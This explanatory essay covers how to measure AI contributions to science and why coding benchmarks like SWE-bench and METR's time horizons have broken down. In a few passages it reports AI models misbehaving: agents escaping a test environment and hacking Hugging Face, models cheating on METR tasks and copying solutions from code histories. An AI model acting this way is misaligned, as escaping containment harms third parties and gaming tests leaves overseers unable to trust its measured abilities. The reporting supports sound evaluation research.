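# Measuring AI progress in scientific research, and making AI companies' claims about it checkable

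## What counts as an AI contribution to science?

An AI contribution to science is any part of a scientific result that came from an AI system and not from a person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces such contributions back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data. King also describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments itself and updated the probability of each hypothesis afterwards. He calls Adam the first machine to discover new knowledge in this way, but his own group built it, so the claim is partly about his own work.

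The claims have since become far larger, and companies now make many of them. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, worked out with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) includes all three in its chronology of the field.

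Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. An unreleased model is one that its developer uses internally and outsiders cannot run. The unit-distance disproof and the 722 manuscripts both came from unreleased models, so nobody outside OpenAI could give the same model the same question and compare the results.

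An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a computer or a search engine. Liu defines it as a model plus a "harness", meaning all the software around the model. When the model writes a request, say for a literature search, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. In one comparison Liu gives, GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its ordinary web interface, produced a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while Rethlas, an agent built on GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu works on these agents and selected the case, so it shows that a harness can make the difference but not how often it does.

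A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes one called Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge.

### How a result comes to be accepted

Researchers usually begin by posting a preprint, a manuscript that anyone can read online before a journal has reviewed it. In peer review, a journal then sends the manuscript to referees, specialists who look for errors and judge whether the work is new and worth publishing. Referees rarely repeat an experiment, so in the laboratory sciences much of the confidence in a finding comes from replication, in which other groups do the experiment with their own equipment and get the same answer. In mathematics, a correct proof settles the matter without an experiment. Mathematicians find out whether a proof is correct by reading it or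 by translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

These stages can happen at very different times. OpenAI released about half of its 722 manuscripts without verification, and Liu records that three were withdrawn over a sign error and fourteen revised within days. The day after the Riemann proof was announced, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication,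 according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

### A ladder of contributions

AI contributions fall on a ladder of five rungs, ordered by how much of the intellectual work passes from people to the system:

1. Finding known results in the literature, as when ChatGPT pointed the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney to a forgotten solution of a problem posed by Erdős.
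2. Carrying out a defined task, as when AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids.
3. Proposing a hypothesis that people test, as when Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed a new therapeutic use for an existing drug.
4. Producing a whole result from a question that people posed, as when Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, calculated a set of constants that mathematicians had been unable to determine in general.
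5. Choosing the question itself, as a system would do if it decided unprompted which problem in a field deserved the next year of work.

AI contributions at the lowest level are more common than headlines suggest. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open mathematical questions, which a website tracks. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to solve about 100 of these in the months after October 2025, mostly through a kind of improved literature search. This work is useful but easy to mistake for a higher-level contribution, as a mistaken announcement about Erdős problems showed that same October. Sometimes the mistake is discovered only later. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) left one supposedly open Erdős problem out of its classification of Aletheia's results because the problem turned out to be nearly identical to a question on a 2012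 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team.

A defined task differs from a hypothesis in who has the idea. People fixed the form of AlphaFold's question in advance. Robin, which *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) counts among the most autonomous systems of its time, produced the idea itself, and people then had to test it in the laboratory. Similarly, in 2021 mathematical work on knots, a trained network picked out a correlation that mathematicians turned into a theorem. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the network's role as that of "an intuition pump".

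Most of the excitement is about the fourth rung, and Aletheia's work on constants called eigenweights is a fairly clear example. Tony Feng and two co-authors had calculated some eigenweights but did not know how to get all of them in closed form. Google DeepMind gave the general problem to Aletheia, in which one part generates a solution, a second looks for flaws and a third revises, until the second part approves or the attempts run out. Aletheia found a method in algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the people who had posed the problem. Feng and colleagues report that all the mathematical content came from the AI, without human intervention. People wrote the final paper because, in the team's view, authors are responsible for everything in a paper and only humans can take that responsibility. Feng is also a lead of the Aletheia project, so this account comes from the system's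 own developers, although they published the prompts and outputs.

Many results fall between rungs. According to International Business Times' summary of Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, he chose the line of attack, and Claude then took the argument into mathematics he had not fully mastered. On that account, Claude did far more than complete a defined task, but it did not produce the whole result from a bare question.

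On the top rung, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (April 2026) found no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow searches through a space that people had laid out beforehand. The unit-distance disproof came a month later, so that finding now looks dated for solving problems, though it has held up better for choosing them. Erdős posed the unit-distance problem, and Riemann posed his own. King likewise finds that present systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of an open mathematical model rated how independently AI had carried out each part of their own work. No part reached the highest of their five levels, at which the AI also identifies the research objectives.

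There is also a difficulty in principle, because somebody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. A system could generate any number of questions, and the April paper allows for a separate "AI mathematics" that people already know or do not care about. Mathematicians place a high value on asking good questions. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes a tool meant to support them, cites Georg Cantor's view that proposing a question is worth more than solving it.

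A result on a high rung is not necessarily important. For this reason, Feng and colleagues propose two separate scales, one for how much the AI did and one for how much the mathematics matters. Of the four open Erdős problems that Aletheia solved autonomously, they rate three as having negligible novelty and one as having minor novelty. They rate the eigenweights paper higher, as publishable research, but claim no major advance for any of the autonomous results. AlphaFold, by contrast, is important despite being only on the second rung, and its database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

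Most other scales grade systems, while the rungs above grade single contributions. King has six levels of autonomy, from an ordinary computational tool up to open-ended research. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) cites a scale by Haase and Pokutta that runs from "Digital Pen" to "AI Co-Creator". Grading a system is convenient but can mislead, because one system may contribute at different levels to different results. Aletheia produced all the mathematics in the eigenweights paper but only intermediate propositions for two other papers. A high grade can also reflect how a system's steps are connected rather than what it contributes to science. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) defines its top level by whether results feed back into the next step, and it places the AI Scientist there, a program from the company Sakana that generates ideas, runs computer experiments and writes them up. The same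 survey warns that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment, and King describes the insights from this sort of software as largely incremental.

### Capability, contribution and acceleration

When a company says that its AI is doing science, the claim may be about capability, contribution or acceleration. Capability is what a model can do on a defined test. Contribution, which the ladder measures, is what a model did towards one result. Acceleration is how much faster a project or a whole field advances because of AI.

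An invented case shows the difference between a model's capability, its contribution to a problem, and its effect on how soon the problem is solved. A chemistry group wants to know why its catalyst stops working after forty hours. It has access to a model that outscores professional chemists on a test of several thousand questions, but for a year it uses the model only to tidy up grant applications, which contributes nothing to the catalyst problem. In the second year, someone asks the model for possible explanations and gets six. The group has one reactor and each test takes six weeks, so it tests them one at a time, and the fourth turns out to be right. The model has now made a real contribution, because it proposed a hypothesis that people tested and found to be true. But the four tests took 24 weeks, and the group had long had a booking at a microscope facility in week 24 that would have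 shown the cause directly, so it would have had the answer just as soon without the model.

If the right explanation had been first on the list, the group would have had its answer in six weeks and saved eighteen. That still wouldn't show that catalyst research as a whole had sped up, because the next group might also be waiting for a reactor.

Real evidence has the same gaps. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the best models beat the average of human experts across more than 2,700 chemistry questions, while the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries remained short. The report mainly covers 2025, and AI has advanced a long way since then, at least in mathematics. On the other gap, *ZGCM-1* states explicitly that its levels describe autonomy, not gains in productivity. An AI that does a job alone may still be no faster than a person.

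Capability, contribution and acceleration each need different evidence. Anyone who can run a model can test its capability, and can repeat the test if the score looks odd. Establishing a contribution requires a record of who supplied what, including the prompts and the failed attempts. Acceleration is the hardest to show, because it means comparing the work with how it would have gone without AI. A correct proof from an unreleased model is therefore good evidence that a result exists, but outsiders can't tell from the proof alone how often the model succeeds, how much people helped, or whether the field advanced any faster.

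### Specialised tools and general models

Both specialised systems and general language models contribute to science. Jedlička distinguishes four kinds of AI: specialised scientific AI, which people build for one narrow job; assistants, which respond to requests; agents, which pursue longer tasks; and hybrid systems, which also control laboratory equipment. AlphaFold belongs to the first kind, as does a system that found faster ways of multiplying small matrices. It is fairly easy to say what these tools did, because people defined the task beforehand. King grants that prediction of this quality is impressive but denies that it amounts to scientific autonomy, since a predictor does not pick the question or design the decisive experiment.

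The recent disputes mainly concern general language models. Mathematicians have argued over credit for OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and biologists over the enzyme system that Anthropic says Claude helped to discover. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. Liu notes that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. Lean certificates can't settle this because they verify the proofs, not where the ideas came from. A general model has been trained on much of the published literature and may have contributed at any stage of a project. To find out what level of contribution it made, outsiders depend on whoever kept the record, which for an unreleased model is usually the company making the claim.

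## Who wants evidence of AI's scientific work, and why?

Companies, scientists, governments and forecasters want evidence of what AI does in science for different reasons. AI companies want to win customers and investors, and to find out how good their newest models are. Scientists have to decide whether to rely on a result and whether their own project is still worth doing. Governments set safety rules and research budgets. Forecasters try to estimate how soon AI could take over the work of AI researchers, and a single proof is of very little use for that estimate, even though it can be almost all the evidence a mathematician needs.

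### What companies want

OpenAI says it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to benefit all of humanity. Scientific discoveries are an obvious benefit to point to. In an interview that Cheeky Pint (2026) published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, conceded that his field had not explained well why the possible downsides of AI were worth it. He said people hear that a model may someday cure cancer, and then that they may lose their jobs and any control over their future. A theorem that a model has already proved is a result the company can show people now.

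AI companies also want to sell to scientists. Buntz reports in *Sam Altman says a machine for scientific discovery is closer* that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has described licences, intellectual-property agreements and prices tied to outcomes, which would give the company a share of the value of discoveries. Anthropic has begun its own drug-discovery programmes. A pharmaceutical firm is unlikely to give up a share in a future drug without some evidence that the model can help find it.

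For the Navier–Stokes result announced on 8 September 2026, about 10,000 agents worked for some 88 hours, and OpenAI representatives told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* calls the problem "important but useless" and argues that OpenAI was after prestige. OpenAI began the work after hearing rumours of an effort at Anthropic, which fits that reading.

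Prestige is worth money, though. It probably helps a company hire mathematicians, and it matters to investors. OpenAI's valuation reached $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman* (2026). A company heading for a stock listing has to persuade buyers that it will earn money in markets where it earns little today, such as science.

AI companies also want evidence for their own use, to tell whether a new model is better than the last one. They can't tell this from a saturated benchmark, on which the best models all score close to the maximum. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI widened its mathematical evaluations to roughly 4,000 problems after its existing benchmarks saturated. Earlier in 2026, Altman talked to a group of editors about First Proof, a set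 of ten research-level problems without published solutions. He believed OpenAI's model had solved seven of them. Forbes India's *Sam Altman On Future Of AI Models India And Democratizing Power* quotes him as saying that First Proof may be "the most important evaluation remaining".

The 722 manuscripts came partly from a test that OpenAI had its own reasons to run. That makes them more believable as evidence, because a company that fools itself about its own model makes bad decisions. But OpenAI chose what to publish from the test.

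### What scientists and governments want

The October release left mathematicians with a lot of proofs to check. Only about 42% of the main results came with a formalization, or translation into Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Anyone who wants to build on one of the other results has to read the proof or wait for someone else to read it.

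Late that month, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. This is the assumption that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the method. Computer scientists have used it to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer hold if the hypothesis is false. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reported that the result had passed a check in Lean, while TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reported that it had no peer review or independent verification. Both can be true, since a check arranged by the company is not independent. Meanwhile, a researcher halfway through a paper that assumes the hypothesis has to decide whether to finish it.

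Thore Husfeldt of the IT University of Copenhagen called the result on the exponential time hypothesis "fantastic", but he also told reporters that AI results arriving every week or two "annihilate the ongoing research projects of many people". A doctoral student choosing a four-year topic would therefore want to know what companies' internal models can already solve, and she can learn only part of that from published results.

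Governments want warning of dangers as well as news of benefits. A model that can make new discoveries in biology might also help someone make a pathogen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists biological misuse and cyberattacks alongside faster scientific discovery, and points to early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that published safety information would help policymakers decide whether they need further regulation.

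Funding agencies need evidence about acceleration to decide how to spend research budgets. If models propose good hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, a government gets more from buying laboratory equipment than from buying access to models. The chemists with the failing catalyst, for instance, were short of reactors. A list of impressive discoveries wouldn't reveal such a shortage, because it leaves out what the scientists were waiting for. A security agency mostly needs evidence about capability, and needs it before the model is in use.

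### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Many of the most striking results came from unreleased models that outsiders cannot try, and OpenAI has given no release date for the one that wrote the 722 manuscripts. Public knowledge lags because outsiders get a model some time after its developer does, and hear of a result only when the developer decides to announce it.

People noticed this gap well before the recent run of theorems. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) pointed out that newspapers were reporting a slowdown just as OpenAI's o3 model was setting records on difficult technical tests. Most people don't do graduate-level science, so they had no chance to notice the improvement. The article also shows how unreliable public evidence can be. It later dropped a reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in materials research because MIT had retracted the paper.

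Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but they can't freely share it. In the post *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just led a public assessment of risks at AI companies complains that evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced models, have to justify in advance every item they want to publish. The writer would prefer companies to open up their research altogether.

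Altman confirmed in the Cheeky Pint interview, released on 29 October 2026, that OpenAI had more unpublished breakthroughs ("We do. Of course."). According to TechRadar, he also said that humanity deserves fundamental knowledge and that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery".

These statements don't quite contradict each other. Checking and writing up a proof takes time, and scientists had already criticised OpenAI for poor attribution and doubtful verification, so some delay may reflect care. But others accused the company of gatekeeping, and outsiders can't tell care from gatekeeping without knowing how many results OpenAI holds, in which fields, and for how long. The word "fundamental" is also vague. A company that plans to earn money from intellectual property will presumably keep some discoveries to itself, and a promising drug molecule may not count as fundamental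 knowledge.

At an event in Abu Dhabi, Altman went further and said that AI had become mostly smarter than the smartest scientists during 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*. He may have had unreleased models in mind, but he named no test, so outsiders have nothing to repeat.

### Early calls for disclosure

In October 2024 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that the public knew too little. The four measures include legal protection for employees who report dangers. Companies would also publish the goals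 and principles they train their models to follow, and their reasons for believing that the models won't cause a catastrophe.

The remaining measure, which bears most directly on unreleased models, would require a frontier lab to tell the public when it first observed a "novel and major capability", but not how it had achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that a company could otherwise build a world-changing system more or less in secret, and they thought the situation in 2024 was already uncomfortably close to that.

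Their proposal could miss major scientific advances because it lets each lab define what counts as a major capability in its safety plan, and those plans are mostly about dangers. For example, a model that settled a famous question about fluids might not trigger any disclosure.

In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* described a growing coalition for transparency that included Ball, Kokotajlo and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Shortly before Ball joined the White House science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a rule could apply to models that a company never releases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a report to the governor by Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025), informed the state's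 later law, SB 53.

The companies have also come to support parts of the idea. Anthropic's proposal covers safety frameworks and system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model. System cards usually appear when a model is released, so they reveal little about what a company has in-house. In September 2026 OpenAI called for AI companies to be required to publicly disclose their progress towards AI that improves itself. Kokotajlo has moved on to a more ambitious scheme, AI 2040, which he discussed with Lawfare. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* addresses who should know about ongoing experiments and training runs, and after how long a delay. None of these proposals gives outsiders a general right to learn about scientific results, and Altman's answer about unpublished breakthroughs suggests that OpenAI still decides when they do.

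### From a theorem to automated AI research

Forecasters care about theorems mainly because AI that can prove them might next be able to do AI research. Each generation of models could then help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, which some researchers fear would run too fast for people to control. A forecaster who sees a model solve an open problem may conclude that the automation of machine-learning research must be close, on the grounds that both are original research.

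OpenAI has given dates for that automation. In an October 2025 livestream, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a real AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had met the first goal and made "strong progress" towards the second. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

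The post links this progress to the pace of AI research, but its evidence for the link is data about coding agents. Two days later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. If theorems were good evidence about machine-learning research, we would expect OpenAI's agents to have been very good at that research by then.

OpenAI's agents were improving fast but were still unreliable. The company's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Success also depended on the type of task. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The agents were failing at most tasks that would take a researcher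 an afternoon in the same autumn that OpenAI's systems were producing hundreds of theorems, though the agents may be weaker than the model that did the mathematics. The success rates are also the company's own estimates.

OpenAI's definition of a research intern contains no success rate, so a system that often fails can meet it if it sometimes completes a task of a few days with a person directing it.

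There are good reasons why an AI system might be better at mathematics than at machine learning research. In mathematics, failed attempts can be discarded without affecting the successes. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on around 400, and the other 3,600 don't detract from those results. In machine learning, testing an idea often means training a model, which takes time and expensive chips. Ten thousand agents can all write proofs at once, but they would have to wait for the same computers if each had an idea for a training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that compute could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. People also gave the model its mathematics questions, whereas AI researchers spend much of their effort deciding what to try, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely did such high-level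 planning.

How far should a theorem move a forecaster, then? Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI will automate most machine-learning research by 2030. She thinks that a famous problem would have fallen by now with 90% probability if automation is that close, and with 60% probability if it isn't, because mathematics suits these models either way. By Bayes' rule, the news should raise her estimate to

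0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.

Now suppose she learns instead that agents can complete month-long machine-learning projects without help, and puts the two probabilities at 60% and 10%. The same calculation raises her estimate from 30% to 72%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people can disagree about how far apart each pair of probabilities should be. Someone who thinks that mathematics and machine-learning research draw on the same general ability will put the first pair further apart, so a theorem will change their estimate more.

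The theorem has some value to her because it is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what people have written. Nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, so the ability doesn't depend on a swarm of 10,000 agents. But the rising success rates on actual research tasks are better evidence for short timelines than any theorem.

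### Evidence, advertising and warning at once

OpenAI's post of 6 September is all three of these. It contains figures that outsiders could not otherwise have had. It tells customers, recruits and investors that the company hit a difficult target on time. OpenAI also admits in it, as Fortune (2026) reported, that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay touching on the same subject that day, which led the programmer Simon Willison (2026) to call the day "RSI day".

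It is better to judge each statement in such a post separately, by asking whether the company would have published it if the facts had been different. OpenAI set the intern target, wrote the definition and did the measuring, and missing the target would have been embarrassing, so its claim about the target deserves a lot of skepticism. The finding that agents rarely do high-level planning deserves much less, because it makes the product look worse.

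Warnings are harder to judge, since calling a technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. A sacrifice by the company is better evidence of real concern than a sentence in a blog post. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened security, and a pause like this delays work and costs money.

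How much to discount a company's claim also depends on what outsiders can check. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on a press call before outsiders had seen the proof. The mathematicians in dispute with the company had published Lean versions of their own related results. When a company publishes a proof that anyone can run through Lean, readers can confirm that it is correct without considering the company's motives, but those motives still matter for claims Lean can't check, including the $15 million price and how much of the work the agents did alone.

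## Why is science harder to measure than coding?

Science is harder to measure than coding mainly because a computer can check most code within minutes, while a scientific claim may take years to check and may be the only one of its kind. The most careful measures of AI progress use programming tasks, and even those have had serious problems.

### How a coding test works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned real repairs to software into a test. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposals to change a program's code, from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks, each of which works like this:

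1. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code as it stood before anyone had dealt with the issue.
2. The model edits the code. The original human repairs changed about 33 lines on average, in projects averaging 438,000 lines.
3. A program applies the edit and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them failed on the old code and should now pass. Others passed already and must still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else.
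4. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

Any code that passes the tests counts, even if it differs from the human's repair. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

A percentage like this is hard to interpret, because it depends on how difficult the tasks happen to be. METR, the evaluation group, therefore measures models in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and each model tried each task about eight times. For each model, the team then fitted this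 formula:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

- *t* is the time the task takes a person. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful human attempts.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the formula gives it an even chance.
- β sets how steeply the model's chances fall as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When x is 0, the probability is one half.

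METR measures *t*, and the fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A task that takes a person 240 minutes is two doublings longer than the horizon, so log h − log t = −2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2, so the model's chance of success is σ(−1.2) = 1/(1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.23, or about 23%. It would reach an 80% chance only on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

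Roughly speaking, a model with a one-hour time horizon can do about half of one-hour tasks and can't do the other half, rather than having a 50% chance of success on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that in 83% of cases a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with the success probabilities given by METR's kind of formula, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

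### How the coding measures broke

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had selected as fair, had reached 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three issues, but the model is given a description of only one.

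The audited tasks were the hard ones, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but it amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that reasoned perfectly and had never seen the answers might therefore have scored no higher than about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

However, models had seen some of the answers in their training data, a problem called contamination, because the tasks come from public code that companies also use for training. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the human fix, including the exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that wasn't requested in the bug report but was in a later version of the software.

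OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision flagged 27.4% of them, and experienced engineers flagged 34.1%.

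Even on the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. This can happen when the tests are lenient enough to accept an incomplete repair, or when the model has found the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI has a stake in these findings because its models compete on these tests, but it published examples of the broken Verified tasks, which are easy to check against the public code.

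METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. Once a model solves most of those, few tasks remain that could show where it fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying several professionals to spend days on each one, and some of them will give up. Nguyen and Fithian point out that 29% of the human completion times are already an expert's estimates, used because METR had no valid measurement.

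METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in those times might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it could not rule out no change or a reduction of as much as 60%.

How cheating is scored can matter far more. Models sometimes reach the required score in a way the task's designers would not accept, and METR normally counts these attempts as failures. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours under that rule. Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, or over four doublings, entirely because of how the same attempts were scored.

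Measuring tasks by how long they take people also requires choosing whose time to use. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR says its time horizons are closer to what a newcomer could do in the given time than to what an experienced employee could. That is a problem for measuring science, where a specialist may have spent ten years learning which experiments tend to go wrong.

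The coding measures still have some value despite these problems. The best score on SWE-bench was about 2% in 2023, and broken tests could not plausibly account for all the improvement since. But the measures have become least reliable for the newest models, which people most want to know about.

### From code written to software used

Even perfect tests would measure only capability, and a capable model may not lead to much more software reaching users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

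For developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level. Commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save as they work, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, the finished versions of a program, by 30%. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months.

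The study is observational, so some of the rise could reflect developers adopting a tool just as they were getting busy. The team tried to rule this out by matching people on their recent activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also couldn't see the software that companies write for internal use. Still, the drop from commits to releases is large, and a sensible explanation is that people have to review the code, decide what to ship and fix what breaks, and AI has sped up those jobs much less.

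Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model shows how tight the limit can be. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on it, give them equal weight, and start both at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

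Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

Output also starts at 1. If X grows without limit while H stays the same, the first term disappears and Y approaches (½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. So even an infinite supply of code would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, and the full model has several stages, but the same thing could easily happen in a laboratory with plenty of hypotheses and only one reactor.

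### Coding and science compared

Programmers can test code by running it, but a laboratory experiment produces a measurement that somebody has to interpret. If an AI proposes a drug and it fails to kill cancer cells in a dish, the hypothesis may be wrong, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have been in poor condition. Mathematics is closer to coding because software such as Lean can check a formal proof, though people still have to make sure the proof is of the right theorem.

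Progress is also much easier to measure on tasks that someone has already solved. Every SWE-bench task has a repair that worked, and Kwa and colleagues made sure that someone had completed each of METR's tasks, so when a model fails at one of these, we know the task was possible. If a model fails to prove an open conjecture, the conjecture may be false or beyond anyone's present methods. METR's formula doesn't work here either, because nobody has finished the task and there is no value for *t*. The time since someone posed the problem is a poor substitute, because a question can stay open for fifty years when only a few people have tried it.

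If testers use scientific questions that already have answers, they face the same contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. Published answers end up in training data, and unpublished answers are scarce. I think this is the hardest problem on the list to solve, because questions that are safer from contamination are usually harder to grade.

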